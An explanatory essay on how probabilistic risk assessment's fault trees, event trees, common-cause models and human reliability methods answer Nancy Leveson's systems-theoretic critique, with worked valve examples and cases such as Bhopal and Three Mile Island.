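# Defenses of probabilistic risk assessment against the systems-theoretic critique, and how far they hold for AI

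## What are fault trees and event trees, and what do systems theorists object to?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for working out what could go wrong in a complex system, how likely it is, and how bad the result would be. Engineers use it for nuclear power plants, chemical plants, spacecraft and offshore platforms, and some call it quantitative risk assessment (QRA). Most assessments rely on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and traces back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

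Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for more than twenty years that these diagrams leave out much of what causes modern accidents: shared weaknesses, bad design, confused operators, software that does the wrong thing without breaking, and negligent management. She and other critics draw on systems theory, which treats safety as a property of a whole system and not of its parts. Practitioners of PRA reply that their methods can include all of these causes and that the critics describe the methods at their worst. The argument began over reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and now also applies to systems that include an AI model that learned its behavior from data.

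### How the method works

PRA answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class* (Siu 2021), a seminar for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), credits this definition of risk to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. The NRC adds that modern assessments also address how confident the analysts are in their answers.

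These questions don't require a tree. Siu defines PRA as any risk assessment that expresses likelihood as a probability, whatever technique it uses. Analysts adopted trees because serious accidents are rare. Road deaths are common enough that researchers can compare cars with pickups, or Maryland with the rest of the country, by counting. The world's nuclear plants had run for about 18,700 reactor-years by 2021, and the major accidents on Siu's list are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Those are too few to estimate a particular plant's accident rate. So analysts break the plant down into parts such as pumps and valves, which fail often enough to leave data, and use logic and arithmetic to combine those data into an estimate for the whole plant.

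The reassembly begins with an initiating event, an upset to normal operation such as a broken cooling pipe. For a reactor, according to the NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*, the analyst traces each path through the systems that could respond until it ends in safe recovery or core damage.

A much smaller case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a tank has two relief valves, the second a backup for the first, and each fails to open on one demand in a hundred, a probability of 0.01. The initiating event is a rise in pressure above the safe limit. At the first branch valve 1 either opens or sticks. If it sticks, there is a second branch for valve 2. That makes three sequences:

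- valve 1 opens: 0.99
- valve 1 sticks and valve 2 opens: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099
- both stick: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Only the last of these ends in a rupture. If the pressure climbs too high twice a year, the expected frequency of rupture is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 a year, or about once in 5,000 years.

The figure of 0.0001 holds only if the valves are independent. If A is the failure of valve 1 and B the failure of valve 2, the probability that both fail is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) likewise makes the probability of every event in a sequence conditional on the events before it. Using 0.01 for the second factor assumes that valve 2 is equally likely to fail whether or not valve 1 has failed. If whatever disables one valve always disables the other, the second factor is 1 and the probability that both fail is 0.01, a hundred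 times higher. Analysts use common-cause models for cases between these two extremes.

The fault tree for the same tank has "pressure not relieved" as its top event. Below it, an AND gate joins the failures of the two valves, which means that the event above the gate occurs only if every event below it occurs. With an OR gate, any one of them would be enough. In a real tree, the analyst would then ask why a valve might stick, and continue down to basic events, the causes that are given a probability and not broken down further. NASA lets these be hardware failures, human errors, software errors or anything else that contributes to the top event. The analyst extends the tree at least to the level where failure data exist, and further if two systems depend on each other at a lower level.

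Analysts extract the minimal cut sets from a finished tree. These are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. The tank has one, the failure of both valves. Siriwardana's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of training slides from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, works through a system with eight. Four are pairs of valve failures, and each valve fails with probability 0.001, so each pair contributes one in a million. Two check valves contribute one in a million each, a tank 0.1 in a million, and a pump ten in a million. The analyst adds these probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are all small, and gets 16.1 in a million.

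More than 60 percent of that total comes from the pump, so spending money on better valves would do little for this system. NASA considers such rankings as valuable as the total, and reports that often only 10 to 20 percent of the basic events contribute much to the total. The list of cut sets is useful even without probabilities. A set with one member is a single failure that can bring down the system by itself, and a set of identical parts shows where one defect might disable all of them.

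In a full assessment, an event tree lays out the sequences, and fault trees supply the probability that each safeguard fails. A PRA of the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of sequences and hundreds of fault trees. Its output is a spread of values because the inputs are uncertain. Siriwardana describes the standard procedure, in which software draws a value for each basic event from a range, computes the top event, and repeats this several thousand times. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* states that no single number can sum up the results. Siu finds that current practice interprets the probabilities as measures of an analyst's degree of belief. They draw on accident statistics where available, and otherwise on engineering knowledge and expert judgment.

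### STAMP and STPA

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains accidents in terms of control. Its basic unit is a feedback loop, in which a controller issues control actions to a process and receives feedback about the result. The controller may be a person, a computer or a manager. It chooses its actions using a process model, its representation of the process's current state, which may be an operator's mental model or a few variables stored in software. Safety means keeping the system within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and a loss occurs when the controls fail to do this. They can fail because a part breaks, or because the process model no longer matches the process after feedback was wrong, late or missing.

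Leveson's April 2026 journal article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* applies this to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as its designers had intended, which trapped the gas. The operators thought the reactor was slow to start, so they added heat. Everyone concerned, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene and the catalyst could not react. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. In Leveson's account, no physical safeguard failed before the vessel burst.

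STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding such trouble in advance. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps. First, the analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they ask when each control action would be unsafe. Fourth, they look for scenarios that would explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect. For the third step, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gives a checklist of four possibilities: the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or stops an action too soon or continues it too long.

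Leveson, in *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, applies the procedure to a pair of relief valves much like those above, which an operator opens through a computer. One unsafe control action is that the operator does not send the command to open valve 1 when the pressure is too high. The operator may be dealing with another emergency, may misread the panel because of its layout, or may be acting sensibly on a pressure reading that is too low. Both valves could be working properly in all of these scenarios. STPA produces a list of scenarios and, from them, design requirements. It does not produce probabilities, and Leveson warns workshop attendees who need a risk number that they cannot just attach one to an STPA scenario.

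### The charges against PRA

The critique started with accident models in general. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. She argues that the start of a chain is arbitrary, since one could always add an earlier event, and that the choice of links between events is arbitrary too. Her example is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon named Rozo and later typed "R" into the navigation computer. "R" stood for a different beacon, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations of how the request led to the pilot typing "R", including the crew's haste, the airline's training, and the absence of an international standard for navigation databases. Each fits the facts. She also argues that focusing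 on failure events neglects organizations, software and interactions between components, human error, and the way systems adapt over time.

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, develops this into several specific objections to PRA. She begins with the assumption that initiating events are mutually exclusive, so that only one of them starts any given accident. Her example, from a published analysis, is an offshore oil platform that can collapse because its foundation, its jacket (the steel frame that supports it) or its deck fails. Leveson sees no reason, apart from simpler mathematics, to assume that only one of these failures starts the collapse. If a tight budget, which the model leaves out, led the builder to use poor materials in the foundation, it probably did so in the jacket and deck as well, and one large wave could then break all three together.

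Leveson makes a related objection that these assessments treat failures as independent when they may share a cause. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 caused the worst industrial accident in history, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of operation at once. Leveson writes that an assessment built on event chains would most likely have treated these as separate failures, multiplied their probabilities, and found the combination too unlikely to consider. She traces them instead to common decisions by engineers and managers. Her second example is the *Titanic*, where the belief that the ship was unsinkable probably contributed to the excessive speed, the poor watch for icebergs, the shortage of lifeboats and the lack of lifeboat drills, which could otherwise look like separate pieces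 of bad luck.

She adds that design errors usually affect a PRA's result only through the failure probability of some component. If that probability comes from historical data, it reflects the design flaws of older systems, which may differ from those of the new one. Her main evidence is an explosion at an Air Force installation with two relief valves, where an extensive PRA had missed a wiring error. Analysts also tend to overlook accidents that arise from interactions between working components. Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The moving ferries triggered the device, and on arrival the disabled cars blocked the decks until tow trucks came.

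Leveson argues that methods combining the failure probabilities of components are not appropriate where software is in control or where people make complex decisions. Leveson and Thomas reason that a failure can be given a probability only if it follows some random pattern, which software and human failures do not. Unlike a valve, which wears out, a program always does what its code prescribes. According to Leveson's 2026 article, most losses involving software result from requirements that were wrong or incomplete from the start. Operators now mostly supervise automation, and their errors come from misunderstanding the system's state rather than from random slips.

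The last items on the list are management and safety culture. Leveson holds that there is no effective way to include them in a PRA, "despite many well-intentioned efforts to do so". Analysts either leave them out or invent a figure. She thinks the greatest danger is that a reassuring total then makes engineers overconfident, and design errors go uncorrected. She adds that if people knew enough about a design error to measure it, they would do better to fix it.

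Most of these charges rest on an objection to decomposition, the step that lets analysts cope with scarce data. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts can study parts separately and combine the results only if the parts operate independently, each part behaves in isolation as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the interactions can be examined two at a time. They accept that older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but they think systems full of software do not.

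Leveson's position on causes is less radical than its reputation suggests. The 2026 article states that the new approach "does not throw out the old assumptions" but extends them. Component failures still cause accidents, engineers must still guard against them, and an adequate model must include the traditional chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas had already called that chain a subset of STAMP. The article allows that STAMP might not be the answer, as long as the process industry finds some way to update its tools.

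Leveson makes no such concession on numbers. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, and the 2026 article explicitly contrasts this with defining risk by the probability and severity of failures. It also reports that attempts to extend the traditional hazard analyses to software have not succeeded in practice. The workshop slides say more bluntly that PRA has "never been shown to work", that people are terrible at estimating risk, and that a bad number may be worse than none. Leveson suggests ranking hazards by how far engineers can mitigate or control them, instead of by likelihood. The two sides therefore disagree on two questions, whether the trees leave causes out and whether anyone should compute accident probabilities at all.

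### Represent, find, quantify

An answer to one of these charges can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It helps to ask of every answer whether the method can represent the cause, whether it helps analysts find the cause, and whether it can quantify the cause with a probability they could defend.

A fault tree can include any cause that can be phrased as an event that either happens or does not. For example, "Maintenance crew leaves both valves shut off" could go under an OR gate at the top of the tank's tree, beside the AND gate for the two separate failures. Conditions that do not occur at a clear moment, such as steady pressure to cut costs, fit this format less easily.

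According to NASA's handbook, a fault tree does not model every possible cause of failure, only the faults that the analyst judges realistic. Its gates record what the analyst has thought of, but they do not prompt anyone to consider the maintenance crew, so that idea has to come from experience, a checklist, an accident report or some other method. At Moerdijk, a tree could easily have included a reaction between ethylbenzene and the catalyst as a basic event, but people who believed the reaction impossible had no reason to add it. STPA does prompt the analyst, through its list of unsafe control actions, but the prompts rely on what the team already knows. Leveson herself tells workshop attendees that unknown unknowns and flawed assumptions always remain.

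Some probabilities are more defensible than others, and NASA training material by Siriwardana quantifies the difference. It assigns each source of data an error factor, which by the usual convention is the ratio between the median estimate and either end of the estimated range. Records of the same component on another launch vehicle get a factor of 3, while a non-expert engineer's judgment, reached without a documented process, gets 15. For a valve with a median failure probability of 0.01, the range would be about 0.003 to 0.03 with the launch vehicle records and about 0.0007 to 0.15 with the undocumented judgment. A diagram that prints only the median doesn't show this difference.

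In practice, a cause can pass one of these tests and fail another. An engineer who finds a wiring error will correct it, and then hardly needs its probability. An analyst can also quantify causes that nobody has found, because a valve's failure record in service includes failures from poor design and careless maintenance, whether or not anyone lists them. That record remains a fair guide as long as the new system resembles the old ones. STPA is a method for finding causes and does not quantify them. A practitioner who answers Leveson by pointing out that a basic event may be a software error is right, by NASA's definition, about what a fault tree can represent, but this does not establish whether the analyst would have thought of that particular error or what probability to assign it.

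## Can fault trees represent failures that share a cause?

Critics charge that practitioners treat linked failures as independent, but practitioners reply that they have modeled dependence for decades. They call the failure of two or more components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency published a manual for nuclear analysts, *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, in 1992. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (2026), Ma, Zhang and colleagues trace the main models used by American reactor analysts back more than 30 years and call common-cause failures important contributors to risk.

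Fault trees can represent failures that share a cause, but how well they do so depends on which causes the model includes. An analyst can name a cause in the tree or add a general allowance for causes that nobody has named.

### Naming the cause

Take the tank with two relief valves again, each of which sticks on one demand in a hundred. Suppose that both valves also need electricity to open and draw it from the same supply, which is dead on one demand in a thousand. Each valve now fails if it sticks or if it has no power. The analyst draws an OR gate under each valve and puts the loss of power under both gates. If A and B are the sticking of valves 1 and 2, and E is the loss of power, then the tank has no relief when

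(A or E) and (B or E) = E or (A and B)

The right-hand side is simpler because a loss of power satisfies both brackets at once. The tree therefore has two minimal cut sets, the power failure by itself and the pair of stuck valves, and the total failure probability is about 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. An analyst who instead multiplied the two valves' overall failure probabilities, 0.011 each, would get 0.00012, about nine times too low. Analysts avoid this mistake by giving the power failure the same name in both branches, so that the software treats it as one event.

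The same technique works for a fire that burns through both valves' cables, or for the maintenance crew that leaves both valves shut off. It also works for components that aren't alike. The offshore platform analysis that Leveson criticizes ruled out combinations of foundation, jacket and deck failures, but a fault tree can include them. The analyst could make the large wave the initiating event, let the three parts fail in any combination after it, and put "Builder used poor steel" under all three as a shared basic event.

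Ma and colleagues recommend explicit modeling for digital controls in reactors too. One faulty controller can disable several components, perhaps in different systems, and they want the plant model to show each connection between a controller and the components it can disable. They distinguish this from redundant copies of the same software failing together, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense.

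Naming shared causes in a fault tree works well when an engineer can find them on a wiring diagram or floor plan, but less well for causes such as a bad batch of grease, a misprinted procedure, or a technician who miscalibrates both valves on the same afternoon. Nobody could list all the causes of this kind, and most are too rare to justify a separate branch.

### Making an allowance

The simplest allowance is the beta factor. Let p be the probability that a valve fails for any reason, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that disables the other valve as well. Each valve's failure probability then splits into a shared part, βp, and a part of its own, (1 − β)p. Both valves fail if the shared cause occurs, or if each fails for its own reasons:

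P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The result is approximate because adding the two terms double-counts the rare cases where both events occur. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.009² = 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the independent figure of 0.0001. If the pressure climbs too high twice a year, the expected rate of tank ruptures rises from once in 5,000 years to about once in 460.

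Almost all of that risk comes from the second term, which doesn't shrink when the designer adds more valves of the same kind. If the valves failed independently, a third would cut the estimate from one in ten thousand to one in a million. With the beta factor, the estimate would fall only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. This gives an engineer a reason to use a different type of valve or a different maintenance crew instead of adding a third copy.

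The beta factor also keeps estimates from falling to the very small numbers that assuming independence can produce. Jack Crawford, who spent 17 years in weapons safety in Britain and Australia, once came across an estimate of 1 in 10⁴⁴ for the chance that a mine's fuze would go off too early. He doesn't explain how the analysts reached that figure, but it is hard to see how they could have done so without multiplying many small probabilities as if the failures were independent.

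With three or more components, the beta factor is crude, because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. The alpha-factor model allows for partial damage. For a group of m components, analysts count the failure events in which exactly k components failed from the same cause, and divide by the number of all failure events:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

For a pair of components, α₂ is the share of failure events in which both fail. Ma and colleagues give a value of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. Each such event involves two pumps, so about 2 percent of individual pump failures come in pairs. By the standard of these pumps, the round β of 0.1 in the tank example is rather pessimistic. A β of 0.02 would put the chance of losing both valves at about 0.0003, three times the figure for independent failures.

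### Where the factors come from

The answer is eleven times too low in one model and three times too low in another, so it depends heavily on β. Crawford doubted that anyone knew what β was. In a 2001 article he called beta factors "fudge factors". He conceded that they move the numbers in the right direction, but said they are arbitrary and no substitute for understanding how the parts of a system depend on one another.

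In *From Our Readers*, a letter to the journal that had printed the article, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002) replied that analysts estimate beta factors from recorded cases in which components failed together. They conceded that many statistical analyses assume independence, but said that most good PRAs model dependence. When common-cause failures contribute a lot to the total, analysts look more closely at what might cause them and how to guard against them.

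The reply refutes the charge of arbitrariness, at least for nuclear equipment, but only partly answers Crawford's other complaint. The closer look starts when a large common-cause term appears in the results, so someone must already have decided to group those components together.

The records that Vesely and colleagues had in mind come from American reactors. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory follow the NRC's manual NUREG/CR-6268 to search the plants' failure reports and enter relevant events in a database. Each event gets a cause code. Some codes are for wear or debris, but others are for design errors, faulty installation, inadequate maintenance and inadequate procedures. This strengthens the practitioners' case, because an alpha factor based on these events reflects some bad design and poor maintenance, even if the analyst never thinks about either.

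Some causes are more likely than others to affect more than one component. Ma and colleagues split the pump figure of 0.0107 by cause and get 0.0152 for design and construction, 0.0194 for human error and 0.0347 for the environment, which includes heat, vibration and foreign material. The overall figure is lower than all three because it is an average, weighted by how many failures each cause accounts for, and the remaining causes bring it down. A pump choked by debris is a better reason to check its neighbor than a worn-out pump, which is little evidence of a shared problem.

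This finer breakdown is not yet standard. Its categories often do not match the faults that inspectors find at plants, and it pools data from dissimilar components. Ma and colleagues prefer estimates by type of component for now, and report that nobody plans more research on the breakdown by cause.

A bigger difficulty is that common-cause failures are becoming rarer. The database gained 32.8 events a year in 1997–2001 and only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Complete failures, which disable every component in a group, fell from 25 in the first period to two in the second. The decline is good for the plants, but Ma and colleagues expect it to make the estimates steadily harder. The next update, planned for 2026, will use data from 2011 to 2025, which leaves out the years with the most events.

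For some equipment, there are almost no data on common-cause failures. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, found only five plants with two or more turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply water to a reactor's steam generators when the normal supply fails. From 2006 to 2020, these plants had no common-cause failures of the pumps and at most one independent failure. An earlier version of the estimates wrongly included plants with only one such pump, even though a common-cause failure requires at least two.

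Analysts can still produce a number in such cases because they start with a prior, an estimate from a broader set of equipment, and adjust it with data. With almost no data, the result for the feedwater pumps is the prior or very close to it, so the choice of prior matters. Ma, Schroeder and Smith, in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, noted that no one had published how the priors were developed. Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023), in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, later built separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. According to Ma and colleagues, the new priors are 40 to 70 percent lower than the general ones for pumps and two to three times higher for strainers.

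Vesely and colleagues point out that the uncertainty range of a good PRA often spans a factor of ten or more, so differences of this size are tolerable. They are also much smaller than the error from assuming that failures are independent. For ordinary pumps and valves in reactors, practitioners can represent shared causes and quantify them defensibly.

### The safeguards at Bhopal

Leveson's example of the Bhopal pesticide plant is a harder test than a pair of valves, because its safeguards were such different machines. The refrigeration unit was meant to keep the stored chemical, methyl isocyanate, too cold to react, the scrubber to neutralize escaping gas, the flare tower to burn it, and the water curtain to knock it out of the air. Gauges and alarms should have warned the operators.

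Leveson describes how these became useless on the same night. Demand for the chemical had fallen sharply after 1981, and by 1984 the plant was running at less than half capacity. Under pressure to reduce losses, its managers halved the maintenance and operating staff and severely cut maintenance procedures. They turned off the refrigeration unit to save money, so the chemical sat at nearly 20 °C although the operating manual set a limit of 5 °C. Then they raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C to match.

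Some of the equipment would have failed even in perfect repair. For example, the gas escaped 108 feet above the ground, but the water curtain reached only 40 to 50 feet. The analysis would have to include this design error separately.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the shared cause matters. Suppose a plant has five safeguards, each out of service 5 percent of the time. If they are independent, the probability that all five are out at once is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Leveson expects a PRA to have produced a figure like this.

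Now suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the plant's maintenance has been neglected, and that each safeguard is then out of service with probability 0.9. The probability that maintenance has been neglected and all five safeguards are out is 0.02 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.012. To keep each safeguard's overall probability of being out at 5 percent, its probability of being out in a well-maintained plant must be about 3.3 percent, since 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.033 ≈ 0.05. The chance of losing all five in a well-maintained plant is then so small that it adds almost nothing to the total.

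The probability has risen from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 85, a factor of nearly 40,000. Yet the records for each safeguard, such as the scrubber or the flare tower, would show it out of service 5 percent of the time in both versions. Someone would have to compare the records with one another to notice that the outages coincide.

Cost-cutting at Bhopal probably also made the initiating event, a leak of water into the storage tank, more likely. According to the Indian government, the water got in because a worker was washing pipes and nobody had inserted a metal disk to back up the valves. The person responsible for the disk had not come to work, and the company had abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the job. If neglect makes such a leak ten times as likely, the share of leaks that meet no working safeguard rises from about 1 in 85 to about 1 in 10. Union Carbide's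 lawyers argued that the water was sabotage. If so, cost-cutting did not cause the leak, but the safeguards were in the same condition either way.

A fault tree can represent all of this. "Maintenance neglected" can be a basic event that feeds five branches, just as the power supply fed two, except that neglect makes each failure likely rather than certain. If the leak also depends on neglect, the analyst can run the event tree twice, once for a well-run plant and once for a neglected one, and weight the results. This requires no new mathematics. Leveson predicts that analysts would have treated the failures as independent, which is a claim about their practice rather than about what fault trees can represent, and she doesn't cite an actual assessment of the plant.

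It is plausible, though, as a prediction about ordinary practice. Beta and alpha factors apply within a group of components that the analyst has chosen in advance. The NRC, citing its 1998 guidelines NUREG/CR-5485, describes the members of such a group as "usually similar" in things like mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The estimates by Ma and Kvarfordt likewise have separate entries for pumps, valves, strainers, batteries, circuit breakers and so on. A few groups include components from more than one system, such as the turbine-driven pumps of two cooling systems, but they are still groups of pumps. The refrigeration unit and the flare tower at Bhopal had little in common besides a maintenance budget, so an analyst who followed the usual rules would have had no reason to group them.

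The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) treatment of poor maintenance has the same limit. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) proposed a model for cases where equipment has failed and inspectors also find a flaw in a process such as maintenance. Under NRC guidance, analysts raise the probability of common-cause failure when a lapse at a plant could have affected all the redundant components in a system. In practice, this increase often accounts for a substantial part of the lapse's estimated risk. This is very close to what Leveson asks for, but the adjustment applies only within one common-cause group, so at a plant like Bhopal, a lapse that disabled the scrubber would not raise the flare tower's estimated probability of failure.

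NRC staff and Idaho National Laboratory have discussed whether they overestimate common-cause failures because of uncertainties about grouping and about failures that affect several reactors at one site. Ma and colleagues report a similar concern about emergency generators that serve neighboring reactors, because the available figures come from equipment within a single reactor unit. An analyst can therefore overestimate common-cause failures among similar machines and greatly underestimate them among dissimilar ones in the same study.

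If the analyst treated the five safeguards as a group anyway, with p = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the shared term alone would be 0.005, which is within a factor of three of the 0.012 in the example. The agreement is partly luck, because no database supports a β of 0.1 for a scrubber, a flare tower and a refrigeration unit. But it suggests that even a rough allowance for shared causes would have shown that the figure assuming independence was far too low.

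The same goes for the probability of neglect. The 2 percent is the kind of invented figure that Leveson objects to. If the true value were 0.2 percent, the chance of losing all five safeguards would be about 0.0012. The guess would overstate that chance by a factor of ten, while assuming independence would understate it by a factor of nearly 4,000. A poorly supported estimate can therefore be much better than leaving the cause out, though nobody should read the result as a measurement. Several research groups have tried to derive such probabilities from evidence about how a plant is managed.

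Guesses of this kind are most useful before anyone knows what state a plant will be in, such as when a designer is deciding whether all five safeguards should depend on the same maintenance crew. If the plant in the example is already neglected, the chance that all five are out is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and the 2 percent no longer matters. The refrigeration unit at Bhopal was off, and an analyst who knew this would have put its probability of being out of service at 100 percent instead of 5 percent.

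Vesely and colleagues accept the general point. They write that a PRA is valid only within its assumptions, and that if a plant drifts outside them, the fault lies with whoever keeps using the results. They add that the NRC reviews reactors to check that the assumptions still hold. That is a fair defense of PRA as the NRC uses it, but it depends on inspectors who check the equipment and managers who act on what they find. Two years before the Bhopal accident, a Union Carbide team reported leaking valves, bad pressure gauges, a dead alarm at the flare tower and pipe cleaning without the safety disks, but the plant made none of the changes the team recommended.

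## Can probabilistic methods represent human error and organizational influence?

*Human Reliability Analysis* (French, Bedford and colleagues, 2011) cites estimates that human error contributes to over 90 percent of failures in the nuclear industry, over 80 percent in the chemical industry and over 70 percent of aviation accidents. Analysts in the American nuclear program began to model operators in the 1960s, so critics have a better case when they say that PRA treats people like mechanical components than when they say it leaves people out. Managers are harder to include than operators, because a decision such as cutting the maintenance budget affects many parts of a plant at once, and the effects may take years to appear.

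### Putting an error in the tree

In human reliability analysis, analysts add human failure events to the fault tree as basic events, such as "Operator does not open the backup vent in time". Some happen before the accident, as when a maintenance crew leaves a valve shut, and others happen while operators are responding to it.

The first widely used method was THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published in a 1983 handbook. An analyst breaks a task into steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and draws an event tree in which each step goes right or wrong. Tables give a basic error probability for each step, which the analyst adjusts for conditions such as stress. French and colleagues observe that early methods of this kind treat the operator as one more component of the system.

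SPAR-H, a simplified method that the NRC has used in regulation, treats diagnosis (working out what is happening) separately from action. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, gives a starting error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, including available time, stress, training and procedures, and each rating has a multiplier that adjusts the starting probability.

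Suppose that both relief valves on the tank have stuck, and an operator has to recognize this and open a backup vent. Stress is high (a multiplier of 2), the situation is moderately complex (2), and the displays are poor (10). The combined multiplier is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40, which would give 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. With three or more unfavorable factors, the manual requires a correction. If N is the basic probability and C the combined multiplier, then

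P(error) = N × C / (N × (C − 1) + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 ≈ 0.29

The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the resulting probability can never exceed 1. The analyst would add the small probability of a slip in opening the vent, then put the result under an AND gate with the failure of the valves. With the beta-factor estimate of 0.00108 for losing both valves, the chance of a rupture falls to about 0.0003 each time the pressure climbs too high. Better displays would remove the multiplier of 10 and cut the probability of a diagnosis error to 0.04. Even an engineer who trusted neither number could learn from this that the displays deserve attention.

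Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, acknowledge that the multipliers' origins are not clear from the SPAR-H manual. Most come from THERP, an older method, so SPAR-H relies on much of the same evidence. The factors also overlap. Groth (2009) found that almost every set of performance shaping factors contains interdependent factors and that few methods account for this. In the example, poor displays and a complex situation may be causing the operator's stress. Leaving stress out as a duplicate would lower the estimate from 0.29 to 0.20, a modest change by the standards of PRA. Misjudging what the operator will see and believe can cause a much larger error.

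### Sensible actions on bad information

Human reliability analysts distinguish errors of omission, in which someone fails to do what is needed, from errors of commission, in which someone does something harmful. Omissions are easy to include in a fault or event tree because the operator may fail to act wherever a safeguard depends on them, and the analyst can list these possible failures by going through the emergency procedures.

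Errors of commission are much harder to list, because an operator could press almost any switch at almost any time. The most dangerous ones also seem reasonable to the person making them. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel made it appear shut. Other readings led the operators to think that the reactor's cooling system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water that the core needed. They were following their training but misunderstood the plant's condition. A second operator offered little protection, because a colleague looking at the same panel would probably have agreed with them.

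Leveson considers this kind of error typical of people who supervise automation. SPAR-H can represent it to some extent, with a multiplier of 50 for missing or misleading displays. In the tank example, replacing the 10 with 50 raises the error probability to about 0.67. But to choose that multiplier, the analyst must already know that the display will mislead the operator in this accident.

ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC developed in the 1990s, makes the search for such situations part of the method. Its analysts look for an unsafe act and then for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and human factors that would make the act seem right. They estimate how likely each context is and how likely the act is within it:

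P(error) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(unsafe act given context)

Suppose that a gauge misleads the crew in 1 percent of accidents, and that two crews in three then do the wrong thing. In the other 99 percent, only one crew in a thousand does. The total probability of error is about 0.0067 + 0.001 = 0.0077, and the misleading gauge accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it. An analyst who considered only the ordinary case would produce an estimate almost eight times too low. ATHEANA relies on expert judgment for these probabilities, so its advantage is in identifying possible errors rather than estimating how likely they are.

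The NRC's current family of methods, IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), is meant to combine this kind of search with more structured arithmetic. It divides a crew's work into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, carrying out the decision and coordinating with other teams. IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing particular events and plant conditions, separately estimates the chance that the crew will run out of time and the chance that one of these functions will fail even with enough time.

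### Tests with real crews

For decades nobody had compared such predictions with how real crews performed in the accidents that PRAs describe. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, was the first major attempt. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents in a research control room in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at 15 tasks. The crews did not know in advance what would happen in the simulations. The people who assessed the predictions had not yet seen the crews' results, and the staff who analyzed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions.

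One pair of scenarios began with a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak from the reactor's cooling circuit. The crews had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it within a time limit. In the simple version, one of the 14 crews took too long. In the harder version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation readings were missing, and seven crews took too long. All the crews eventually found the leak, so a "failure" in the study would not always have meant damage to a real reactor.

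A later task closely resembled the situation at Three Mile Island. Seven crews closed a relief valve that kept leaking, and they had five minutes to notice. All seven missed the leak. Their instructions had moved them on to other work, and clear signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes were up. Another seven crews had a version in which the valve's failure to close was apparent, and all of them dealt with it. The crews' skills and training were much the same in both versions, and the difference in failure rate came from the information on the panel.

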